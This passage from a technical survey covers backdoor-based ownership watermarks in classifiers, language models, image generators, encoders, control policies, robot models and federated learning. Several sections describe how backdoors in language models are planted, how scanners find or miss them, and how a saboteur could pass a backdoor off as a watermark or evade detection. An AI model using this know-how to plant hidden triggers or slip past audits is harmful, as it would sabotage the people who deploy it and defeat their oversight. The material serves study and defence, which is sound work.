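3. Put each candidate string before ordinary questions and score three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 backdoored models that responded with a fixed sentence, and in 5 of 6 that responded with insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The exact trigger is often unnecessary. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or word fragment) from the trigger produced the response about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the response.

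Triggers without a fixed phrase are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the sampling step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the trigger.

Outsiders can learn to recognise even a subtle trigger pattern once enough labelled examples leak. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an owner can teach a network a trigger rule through labelled examples alone, somebody with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise the same triggers by running the owner's training procedure on them. This matters for marks such as the blind watermark, whose alterations people cannot see. The outsider must still obtain the examples, and the theorem does not cover triggers written directly into the weights. A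 memorised trigger set with random labels has no common rule for an outsider to learn.

### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who checks a model before a hospital buys it may find a backdoor. A scan can reveal what triggers the backdoor and what the model then does, but not why someone planted it. If auditors reject every model with a backdoor, developers can't sell models whose watermarks are detected, but if auditors allow backdoors that developers describe as watermarks, a saboteur can make the same claim.

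Documenting a planted trigger helps auditors when the developer is honest. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model trained from the start to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The researchers knew what the phrase was for, but an auditor who found it in an undocumented copy would have to rule out other effects. Looking inside the network might not help much, because the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of language.

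Scanners may also miss the marks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner needs the model files and may miss triggers planted for "model fingerprinting", the common name for ownership triggers in language models. This may be because, for fixed responses, the scanner's last step looks for a string that makes the model answer many unrelated questions in the same way. A set of memorised questions, each with its own answer, contains no such string. This less dangerous kind of mark is therefore probably harder to find. A saboteur who copied its design would also escape detection, although the sabotage would work only on inputs prepared in advance.

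Progress on finding backdoors in general is mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether a method can recover the planted trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which also builds a benchmark, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. An auditor who can only flag a model knows that it contains a planted backdoor, but cannot compare that backdoor with the watermark the owner declared.

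A scan that finds no backdoor does not prove that a model has none. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor based on digital signatures to any classifier so that nobody limited to queries and realistic computing time can find even one input on which it differs from the original. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an auditor with the weights and the training data cannot tell whether certain simple networks built on random features have a backdoor. In this second construction, the saboteur runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

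Ordinary trigger marks are much less well hidden than that. But the result means auditors who want certainty would have to check how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding noise to each input to disrupt a possible trigger. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are.

### Conflicts with other protections

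A memorised trigger set can conflict with a model's other protections even if nobody ever discovers the set. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to test whether ownership marks work alongside other protections. Their mark was 100 randomly labelled images from a different dataset. They combined it with adversarial training and with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record.

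| Measure (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger accuracy, mark alone | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| Trigger accuracy, mark with differential privacy | 36 | 30 | 12 |
| Accuracy on adversarial images, adversarial training alone | 95 | 69 | 82 |
| Accuracy on adversarial images, adversarial training with mark | 88 | 51 | 65 |

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a tiny allowance. The usual method caps each example's influence on an update and adds noise. This conflicts with memorising a trigger, which requires a single unusual example to have a strong influence.

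However, the capping and the noise caused most of the damage to the mark, not the formal guarantee. Szyller and Asokan used $\varepsilon = 3$, at which the guarantee still allows a trigger accuracy of up to $1 - 0.9/e^3$, or about 95.5 percent, because a network that never saw a trigger misses its random label 90 percent of the time.

Szyller and Asokan count a drop of more than 30 points as a conflict, and all three marks dropped by more than that. But under the binomial test, 30 matches out of 100 would happen by chance only about 2 times in 100 million, so two of the three marks would still support an ownership claim. The 12 matches on CIFAR-10 are no better than chance. Private training had also reduced that network's ordinary accuracy to 38 percent, so few owners would release it anyway.

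Applying the privacy method only to the ordinary data raised trigger accuracy to 97, 99 and 67 percent. Szyller and Asokan question whether such a model is still private. It should be private for the ordinary records, because further training without those records cannot weaken their privacy guarantee. The triggers lose protection, which matters little if they contain no personal data.

The conflict with adversarial training is more troubling because the networks became easier to fool, although the mark survived at 97 percent or better. Training on the triggers without adversarial changes barely helped, leaving accuracy on adversarial images at 89, 51 and 69 percent. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the triggers are closer to ordinary data inside the network than they look, and that their random labels therefore create pockets of wrong answers that an attacker can reach. If a road-sign classifier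 lost 17 points, as the CIFAR-10 network did, that would probably endanger more people than a leak of the 100 abstract images.

The buyer may not know that a watermark conflicts with some training methods, because one firm may supply the data, another train and watermark the model, and a third deploy it. Szyller and Asokan recommend that suppliers state in advance which training methods are incompatible with their watermarks. In their tests, a fingerprinting method called dataset inference avoided both conflicts, but it also wrongly flagged independent models as stolen when their training data resembled the owner's.

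### Marks designed to be harmless

Researchers who mark datasets have debated the hazard most directly. They alter some images in a published dataset so that any model trained on it acquires the mark. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) used pattern triggers and called the result harmless. Some of the same researchers changed their minds in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which points out that anyone who knows the pattern can control the answers of every model trained on the dataset.

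Li, Bai and colleagues' remedy is to give each image with the pattern a random label, which makes the network's answer unpredictable. To test a suspect network, the owner compares its confidence in the true class with and without the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the marked network was 90.6 percent accurate, against 92.5 percent for an unmarked one, and the test gave a p-value of $10^{-36}$. The wrong answers were spread widely over the classes, so they call this mark harmless too.

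The pattern still caused errors on 92.3 percent of the test images. A targeted pattern that always works causes errors on only 90 percent, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. The attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the model gives, but often does not need to. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can succeed if the model mistakes it for almost any other sign. An attacker who can query the model might also alter the image slightly and try again until the model gives the preferred answer.

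Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, argue that no backdoor mark can be truly harmless, because it works by making the model fail on images that an unmarked model classifies correctly. They define a mark's harmful degree as the share of $N$ verification images that the marked model $\hat C$ gets wrong:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{\hat C(\hat x_i) \ne y_i\}$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is a verification image, $y_i$ is its true class, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. To lower $H$, they reverse the usual design and make the marked model correctly classify images that other models get wrong. They first train an image transformation that preserves what the picture shows but leaves its internal features with much less in common with those of ordinary images, so ordinary networks misclassify the results. They then make faint changes to some correctly labelled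 images in the dataset, so that a network trained on it learns to classify the transformed images correctly.

Someone who learns the transformation cannot use it to fool the marked model, but a leak would let attackers fool models trained without the dataset, because the transformation is designed to produce images that people can read and unmarked networks cannot. The evidence is also weaker than with random labels. The expected answers are correct, as in frontier stitching, so an independent developer's better model might pass the test without having been trained on the dataset.

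### The case for beneficial backdoors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, argue that a backdoor can be useful or harmful, depending on the behaviour it controls. They plant four kinds in language models, which make a model refuse harmful requests, change its style, give restricted answers or state its origin. Each trigger is a phrase in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message. Training used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. Across four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the planted behaviour appeared in an average of 97 percent of cases with the trigger and in under 2 percent without it. The models always stated their origin when the trigger for that behaviour was present, and never did so without it.

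Using the identity trigger as an ownership mark removes most of the hazard, because a stranger who learns the phrase can only make the model name its owner. A classifier has no such neutral answer, since every label it can return means something to its users. However, a thief can easily block the mark by filtering out the owner's name or not letting outsiders write the system prompt. Further training on code also weakened some of the planted behaviours.

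The access trigger is riskier because anyone who knows it can unlock privileged medical answers, and changing it requires retraining the model. The proposal does not solve the auditor's problem either. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as transparent and auditable but also invisible to end users, and they leave verification tools to future work. If developers routinely planted several triggers in each model, a malicious one would be harder to identify.

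### Locking, disclosing or depositing the triggers

Fu and Li keep the trigger pattern but train the network to ignore it until the owner adds a secret change to the weights. An attacker who learns the pattern therefore cannot use it against customers' copies. A trusted authority issues the change, so an owner cannot design one to fit somebody else's model. But the judge has to modify the suspect's weights to run the test, which gives up the main advantage of a trigger mark, that ownership can be proved through queries alone.

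*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) instead places a signature checker beside the classifier. The checker controls the answer only when the input carries a valid signature. Revealing one signed trigger in court should not help anyone make another, so the remaining danger is theft of the signing key. Fine-tuning the classifier does not affect the mark, but the mark does not carry over to an extracted copy, and a thief with the weights may be able to find the checker and remove it.

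Publishing the triggers would let every auditor recognise them, but it would also let thieves train them away and, if the trigger is a pattern, let anyone attack the model's customers. It is more practical to deposit the triggers in escrow with an independent body. An auditor who finds a planted response can then ask whether the owner registered it. For memorised triggers, the commitments in Adi and colleagues' scheme could serve the same purpose, because the owner can open the commitments for the trigger the auditor found and keep the rest secret.

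Registering a trigger explains the responses that an auditor finds, but a saboteur can register one too. The depositary therefore has to judge each trigger by what a stranger could do with it, whatever its stated purpose. It would accept a hundred abstract images with arbitrary labels but reject a pattern that changes diagnoses, even if an honest owner planted it. The store would also attract thieves. After a break-in, owners of memorised trigger sets would lose their evidence, and thieves could use stolen patterns to harm the owners' customers.

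## Marks in image generators, pretrained encoders and control policies

A classifier shows its mark by giving a wrong label, but an image generator returns a picture, an encoder returns a list of numbers, and a robot's control policy returns a movement. Owners of these models need some other response that an independent model would not produce, and a way to score it. Random labels give classifier owners an exact binomial test, but owners of these other models mostly have to set thresholds by measuring unmarked models, which makes their false-positive rates less certain.

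### Two ways to mark an image generator

The owner of an image generator can plant a response to a secret input, as in a classifier, or hide a message in every picture the generator produces. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) hides a message by training the generator so that a separate decoder network can read the same string of bits from any of its images. The owner can then check images found on the internet, without querying the suspect model.

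A hidden message of this kind alters every customer's images, and a thief can attack it by editing the images. A watermark that appears only in response to a secret input doesn't change ordinary images, but the owner must be able to send that input to the suspect model, and a thief who recognises the input can refuse to answer.

Some designs combine a secret trigger with marks hidden in the generated images. *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) plants a fixed QR code that appears only with a trigger key, and also hides marks in the generated images. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), secret words in the prompt determine which message the image carries.

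### Logos from a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) train the generator to add a company's logo to its image when it receives a trigger.

The first of the three generators, DCGAN, turns 128 random numbers into a picture. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0, so nearly all lie between −3 and 3. To make a trigger, the owner sets five of the numbers, at chosen positions, to −10. The other two generators take an image as input, so the owner instead pastes a patch of random noise onto that image.

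Training adds one term to the generator's ordinary loss $L_G$:

$$L = L_G + \lambda\,\big[1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(G(x_w), y_w)\big]$$

Here $G(x_w)$ is the image the generator makes from the trigger, and $y_w$ is the image the owner wants, with the logo. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. To test a suspect model, the owner sends triggers and compares the logo in the output with the original. Ong and colleagues consider an SSIM above 0.75 high enough to support an ownership claim.

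| Generator | Task | Logo score, marked | After fine-tuning | After somebody adds a second mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Making small pictures | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| SRGAN | Enlarging pictures | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CycleGAN | Turning street maps of labels into photographs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Marking hardly changed the quality of ordinary outputs. The logo survived fine-tuning, but a thief who planted another logo with the same method pushed the owner's below the threshold on all three generators. Ong and colleagues point out that this also made the models worse. DCGAN clearly deteriorated, but CycleGAN's per-pixel accuracy fell only from 0.58 to 0.57. Their fallback is a separate signature in the signs of certain weights. It survived every attack, but the owner needs access to the weights to read it.

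The value −10 matters because the generator has to distinguish triggers from ordinary inputs. When Ong and colleagues used 0 instead, an ordinary value, the logo score dropped to 0.37. Normal pictures also got much worse, and their FID (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) rose from 26 to 276. But a thief can easily reject inputs containing a value as extreme as −10. Many services also draw the random numbers themselves, so the owner of a generator like DCGAN may have no way to send the trigger.

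### Secret prompts for diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. It learns to do this from real images with added noise. In a text-to-image model, the user's prompt guides the process, so the prompt is a convenient place for the owner to put a trigger.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, so that the prompt "[V]" produces one fixed picture, such as a QR code. They minimise

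$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\eta_t\,\big\|x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\ \tilde c) - \tilde x\big\|_2^2\Big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_1$$

The first term adds noise $\epsilon$ to the secret picture $\tilde x$, in an amount that depends on the step $t$, and penalises the model if it can't recover the picture when given the secret prompt $\tilde c$. The factor $\eta_t$ sets how much each step counts. The second term penalises changes from the original weights $\hat\theta$.

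Without the second term, the model learned the QR code but gradually lost the ability to generate detailed images for other prompts. When $\lambda$ was too large, its other images were good but the QR code no longer scanned. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 gave a usable compromise. Adding common words to the trigger prompt, as in "a photo of [V]", made images for other prompts worse, while using a rare token alone had little effect on them.

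An unrelated model has practically no chance of drawing a particular QR code, which can contain the owner's name or address, so accidental matches are much less of a concern than with a ten-class classifier. Piracy is a greater concern because marking took only 15 minutes on four graphics processors and needed none of the original training data. A thief could plant a rival QR code just as quickly, so the owner still needs a dated commitment.

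Other schemes vary the trigger or the response:

- *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (2023) inserts a rare word such as "ikun" into an otherwise normal prompt, and the model answers with the watermark picture.
- *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process* (2023) uses a secret pattern $b$ instead of a word. Alongside ordinary training, the model learns to remove noise from a second, secret set of images after the owner has blended each noisy image $x_t^w$ with the pattern, as $\gamma_1 x_t^w + (1-\gamma_1)b$. To bring back the secret images, the owner has to control the model's noisy input, and an ordinary prompt box doesn't allow that.
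- SleeperMark answers a secret prompt with a normal-looking picture that contains a hidden string of bits. A decoder reads the bits, so the response doesn't have to be the same picture each time.

### How reliably do marked generators respond?

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cert-LAS* that such schemes assume "faithful" verification, in which the suspect model still responds to the trigger as its owner intended. They tested this assumption on SleeperMark and on Zhao and colleagues' mark.

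The first test assumed a thief who inspects incoming prompts. GPT-2, a small language model, scored how surprising each word was in its context, and the triggers from Zhao and colleagues and from SleeperMark both stood out, with suspicion scores of about 96 percent. The thief can then generate pictures with and without the suspicious word and compare how much they vary. This comparison exposes Zhao and colleagues' trigger, which changed the variation by 93 percent because it always produces the same picture, but not SleeperMark's, which changed it by only 2 percent.

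Qi and colleagues then changed the model's weights slightly, either at random or in the direction that damaged the mark most. For SleeperMark, random changes had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 before detection fell noticeably, while changes in the most damaging direction had to reach only 0.0003. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have overstated the mark's robustness about thirtyfold.

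### A mark without a trigger

Cert-LAS uses ordinary prompts such as "cat" and "dog" instead of a secret prompt. The owner hides the mark in how a private classifier labels the resulting pictures.

The classifier is a frozen copy of the original diffusion model. To classify a picture $x$, it adds noise $\eta$ to it and predicts that noise twice, once with the prompt "cat" and once with "dog". The prompt that gives the better prediction wins. In symbols, each prompt $y$ has an average error

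$$E(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\eta - \varepsilon_\phi(x_t, y)\|_2^2$$

and its probability is proportional to $e^{-E(x,y)}$. The owner trains the generator to make pictures that this classifier gets wrong, so that it might take a picture of a cat for a dog. A second loss term keeps the pictures close to those of the original model. People still see a cat. When Qi and colleagues tried other classifiers at verification, the test failed with all of them.

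The judge needs the suspect model's weights. As in certified training for classifiers, the judge makes many noisy copies of the model. Each layer gets noise in proportion to how much fine-tuning usually changes it, because those layers are where a thief's training is most likely to do damage. The judge then has the copies generate pictures and records WR, the share that the private classifier puts in the target class. An unmarked reference model goes through the same test, and its share is at most $\zeta$. With $M$ noisy copies and $N$ pictures from each, the published threshold simplifies to

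$$\mathrm{WR} - \zeta > t_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{WR}(1-\mathrm{WR}) + \zeta(1-\zeta)}{MN}}$$

where $t_\alpha$ is the cut-off of the t-distribution at significance level $\alpha$. The gap between the two models must be large compared with the random variation expected in $MN$ pictures. The formula treats all these pictures as independent trials, although pictures from the same noisy copy may well succeed or fail together. If they do, the true false-positive rate is higher than $\alpha$.

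The table shows how often, in percent, each test identified the marked model, with thresholds meant to wrongly flag one unmarked model in a million. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. DreamBooth teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs.

| Change to the model | Zhao and colleagues | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, no noise in the test | Cert-LAS, noise in the test |
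|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA (rank 20), 2,000 steps | 0 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 20.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Full fine-tuning on faces, 400 steps | 13.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Full fine-tuning on faces, 2,000 steps | 0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Deliberate attack, weights moved by 0.2 | 78.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Deliberate attack, weights moved by 0.4 | 0 | 86.1 | 0 | 100 |
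| Deliberate attack, weights moved by 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.5 |

Ordinary customisation removes the fixed QR code, but SleeperMark survives it almost intact. Zhao and colleagues describe their marked model as robust to further fine-tuning with DreamBooth, but they mainly showed that it still generates good images. They list sensitivity to customised fine-tuning as a problem for future work.

Cert-LAS did best overall, but only when the judge added noise to the suspect model's weights. Without the noise, the smallest deliberate attack erased Cert-LAS's mark completely, while SleeperMark's was still almost fully detectable. An owner limited to queries can't add the noise, so SleeperMark is the better of the two for that owner against a deliberate attack, even though its prompt is easy to spot.

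Cert-LAS also has a guarantee, based on the same kind of bound as the certificate for classifiers. The certified radius is the largest distance a thief can move the weights with the test still certain to succeed. At the standard noise level, it was 1.48, compared with 0.81 when every layer received the same noise. With 20 percent more noise, the two radii were 1.68 and 0.45.

The radius is in multiples of the noise, which averaged only 0.01 per weight, so a radius of 1.48 means moving the weights a total distance of roughly 0.015. Fine-tuning a model this large would normally move them much further. The guarantee covers only very small changes, so the case for using Cert-LAS against real thieves depends on the test results in the table.

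### Encoders and the classifier on top

An encoder turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Developers train encoders on huge unlabelled datasets, and other firms train small classifiers on the embeddings for their own tasks. A thief who steals an encoder and builds a product this way may reveal only the classifier's labels.

The owner of a pretrained encoder does not choose the classes or the classifier that other people use with it. Assigning a trigger the label "truck" is useless if a thief uses the encoder to classify chest scans. The mark has to change the embedding in a way that still affects the output of any classifier trained on top.

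If the marked encoder gives every input with a certain pattern nearly the same embedding $v$, a classifier $h$ built on it will answer $h(v)$ for all of them. The owner can't predict which class that will be, but can add the pattern to inputs that normally receive many different labels and check whether they now all receive the same one. *SSL-WM* (2024) uses this approach to detect the mark through classifiers for several image and text tasks, and reports that the mark also survived fine-tuning and pruning.

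The exact binomial test doesn't apply because every trigger gets the same answer. A bold pattern might also push an independent encoder's embeddings together, so the owner has to measure how often that happens. The pattern is also a security risk, because anyone who learns it can force a constant answer from every product built on the encoder, including products the owner doesn't know about.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) reads the mark directly from the embeddings. A private decoder turns the embeddings of trigger images into a vector, and the owner checks how closely it matches a secret one. Training includes a simulated stolen copy to help the mark survive model extraction. The test works on a service that sells embeddings, but not on a downstream product that returns only labels, because the decoder needs the embeddings.

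The 32-bit mark of Chistyakova and Pautov requires even more access. The judge feeds an image into the encoder, stops at a chosen layer, and replaces part of the image's internal representation with one that contains the message. The remaining layers process the result, and a decoder reads the message from the final embedding. The owner plants the mark by fine-tuning the remaining layers, the small network that writes the message, and the decoder together. One loss term keeps the embeddings close to the originals, and another penalises errors in the decoded bits.

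Chistyakova and Pautov tried 12 of the layers in CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, and found that the method's success depended heavily on the layer. In layers 1, 2, 10 and 11, the decoder never recovered the full message. In layer 12, where the activations suddenly become very large, it recovered the full message from 93.8 percent of the images. After they fine-tuned the encoder to outline objects in pictures, the decoder still got at most 4 bits wrong on 98.3 percent of the images. The method failed again in layer 24, the last one they tried.

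Their mark thus survives adaptation to a new task, but it can't be detected from a classifier's output, so the judge has to extract the encoder from the thief's product and run it separately. An owner who expects to get only labels from a suspect service needs a mark like the one in *SSL-WM*.

### Sequences of actions

A control policy chooses an action, such as steering left, based on the current state of its surroundings. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. One odd action is weak evidence of copying, because a state may have several reasonable actions, and the odd action may be dangerous. Researchers have therefore spread the mark over a sequence of actions.

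In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a policy to respond in a particular way to a chosen sequence of state transitions. They tested this on CartPole, a simple simulation in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The mark had little effect on normal performance.

A sequence of actions can provide strong evidence even when each step has only two options. Suppose the owner randomly chooses left or right for each of 20 states. An independent policy would match all 20 choices with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. As with random labels, this holds however biased the policy is. Partial matches are harder to credit because, in a real environment, one wrong action leads to a different state and the rest of the sequence may never occur.

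Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, also mark sequences, but choose states where a changed action does little damage. They modify the reward to teach the policy the new behaviour. To verify ownership, they compare the policy's action probabilities over the sequence with a distribution fixed in advance. This also works for policies that choose actions partly at random. They report that the mark survived fine-tuning and compression.

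### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. At each step, the ones considered here output seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that ordinary behaviour doesn't identify such a model because different models that can do a task tend to do it in similar ways. In a fingerprinting test, the marked model scored 1.000 for similarity with itself, but an unmarked model also scored 0.998.

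Their scheme, GuardVLA, hides a six-bit message in the camera images used for training. The correct actions stay the same, so the model learns its usual job from slightly altered pictures. The owner also trains an unmarked model and a "noise" model, whose images contain other messages. Using all three, the owner then trains two extra parts:

- a trigger projector, which replaces the part that passes visual information to the language model;
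- a classifier, which replaces the part that produces actions and estimates the probability that the model is marked.

To test a suspect model, the judge first checks that the model can still do its tasks and then swaps in the two parts. The detection confidence is the average of the classifier's estimates.

Sun and colleagues tested three models on simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The middle columns show the success rate in percent on four groups of tasks, before and after marking.

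| Model | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long tasks | Detection confidence, unmarked → marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.6 → 96.8 | 96.6 → 96.2 | 98.2 → 99.4 | 94.4 → 91.8 | 0–0.6 → 99.7–100 |
| VLA-Adapter | 95.2 → 95.4 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.4 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 0–0.5 → 99.9–100 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 → 99.0 | 96.8 → 96.0 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 90.8 → 94.2 | 0.03 → 99.85 |

Success rates rose about as often as they fell. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so OpenVLA-OFT's drop on the spatial tasks is an increase from 2 failures to 16, which is probably not due to chance alone. The message may not have caused the drop, because the unmarked models were official releases, and the noise model, which Sun and colleagues trained the same way as the marked one, succeeded only 95.8 percent of the time.

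The mark survived every change tested. Detection confidence stayed near 100 percent after fine-tuning a marked model on a different group of tasks and after retraining it to work with one camera instead of two. Storing the weights in 4-bit form left the confidence at 100 percent but cut the success rate from 96.8 to 86.4 percent. An attacker who knew the detector and trained against it did no better, with a success rate of 86.6 percent. Distillation also failed to remove the mark, but the student started from the marked model's weights and trained for only 400 steps. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the mark would survive if a thief trained a new model from the robot's recorded movements.

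### Can the detector accuse an innocent robot?

There is less evidence on false positives than the near-zero figures suggest. When Sun and colleagues tried a classifier without the trigger projector, it classified an official unmarked model that it had not trained on as marked, with 98 percent confidence. Adding the projector fixed that case. However, the decision threshold comes from many queries to only two reference models, the unmarked model and the noise model. The statistical guarantee covers new queries to models like these, but not how often the detector would flag models from other developers.

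The accuser supplies the projector and the classifier, which together have 427 million parameters, so a dishonest accuser with a copy of an innocent model could train them to recognise it. A judge should therefore require a commitment to both parts made before the suspect model existed, and should also test them on several independent models.

The test also needs more than queries, because the suspect has to let the judge replace parts inside the model, or at least connect to them through an interface. Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal the full weights or the training data, but a thief can still refuse.

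### The risk of triggered motion

A wrong movement can injure a person or break something, a risk that a wrong label on an abstract image doesn't carry. GuardVLA's main test avoids this risk by replacing the part that moves the arm with a classifier. Objects in front of the camera can't trigger the mark either, because it is inactive until somebody installs the trigger projector.

Sun and colleagues also tried a version that produces visible evidence. The judge installs the trigger projector and a special action part, and the marked model then moves the arm along a clearly different path, while unmarked models don't. A court might find this easier to understand than a probability, but changing the arm's path brings back the danger. A path that is safe above an empty table may not be safe when the arm is holding a hot pan or a person is standing nearby. They ran all their experiments in simulation,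 where such a test is harmless, and it would be safer for owners to do the same.

The danger is greater if the robot can encounter the trigger in normal use. Long sequences help, because a robot is unlikely to go through 20 designated states by accident, but somebody could still stage the sequence if it leaked. Behzadan and Hsu suggest that authorised people could also use a trigger to stop a policy gracefully. That could be useful in a factory, but a stranger who learned the trigger of a driving policy could halt a car in moving traffic.

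### Language models that reason step by step

Two schemes mark the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer, so the answer can stay correct. *R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "copyright" spelled backwards as a trigger. When the trigger appears in a maths problem, the model adds unnecessary checking steps to its reasoning, and the owner looks for these. The steps appeared in at least 99.8 percent of triggered answers, and in at least 95.7 percent after fine-tuning. The reported false-positive rate of zero comes from questions without the trigger, so it doesn't measure how an unmarked model would respond to the full test, which also includes instructions designed to bring out the extra steps. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no trigger word. It shifts the model's internal representation of influential words in its reasoning,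 mostly digits in maths problems, towards a secret direction. This slightly changes the probabilities of the next word, and the owner detects the mark from those probabilities. With a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked responses, the test identified the mark every time on four models, and 94.6 percent of the time after quantisation. The test can't be used on services that return only text or that hide the model's reasoning.

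## Marks planted during federated learning

The owners described so far held the training data and controlled the training. In federated learning, no single party does both. Several hospitals might want a joint classifier for chest scans without sharing patients' records, or a phone maker might want better keyboard suggestions without collecting what people type. The holders of the data, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines the results. Each round has three steps:

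1. The server sends the current global model to some or all of the clients.
2. Each of these clients trains it on private data and returns the new weights.
3. The server averages the returned weights to get the next global model.

In the standard method, FedAvg, clients with more data count for more. If client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ training examples in a round and returns the weights $\theta_k$, the new global model is

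$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

A phone maker presumably owns its keyboard model outright, but hospitals that train a model together may own it jointly, and each may want its own proof of ownership. Every client receives the whole model, so any of them can leak it. A mark also has to survive averaging across clients. If one client in ten plants a mark, averaging shrinks its contribution to a tenth. In the next round, the other clients train on data without the triggers, which affects the mark much as fine-tuning would.

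### Marking by the server

In *WAFFLE*, Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) consider a single owner whose clients might steal the model, so the server plants the mark. The server has no training data, so it generates 100 images of random noise as triggers and adds one of ten coloured patterns to each. Each pattern represents a different class, which becomes the label for every image with that pattern.

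The server trains the initial network on these triggers. After every averaging step, it retrains the new global model on the triggers alone until trigger accuracy reaches 98 percent or it has made 100 passes. The clients train as usual. The server marks the model every round because, if it did so only at the end, a client could keep the unmarked model from the previous round, which is almost as accurate.

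The tests ran for 100 to 250 rounds with 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random in each round. When the server planted the mark only before the first round, final trigger accuracy averaged 14 to 16 percent on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 31 percent on MNIST. Retraining after every round raised trigger accuracy to between 98.5 and 99.75 percent. With the noise patterns, ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The retraining added about 3 percent to the computation.

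Tekgul and colleagues require 47 matches out of 100, which they calculate an independent model would reach with a probability below $2^{-64}$. That calculation treats the labels as independent, but ten images share each pattern and label, so a model that sorted the images by pattern would match them ten at a time. If an independent model put each pattern in a different class, it would match at least five of the ten patterns, enough to pass, in about one of every 270 random labellings. Many unmarked models may put nearly all the noise images in one class and match only ten, but the owner would have to measure this.

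The table shows the share of clients that had to pool their data to defeat the mark. For the first three attacks, the stolen copy could lose at most 5 points of accuracy. For screening, the thieves could wrongly flag at most about 5 percent of ordinary queries.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 50% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 40% | 40% |
| Reconstructing the triggers and training them away | 40% | 10% |
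| Screening the owner's queries, when each client has only two classes | not tested | 50% |

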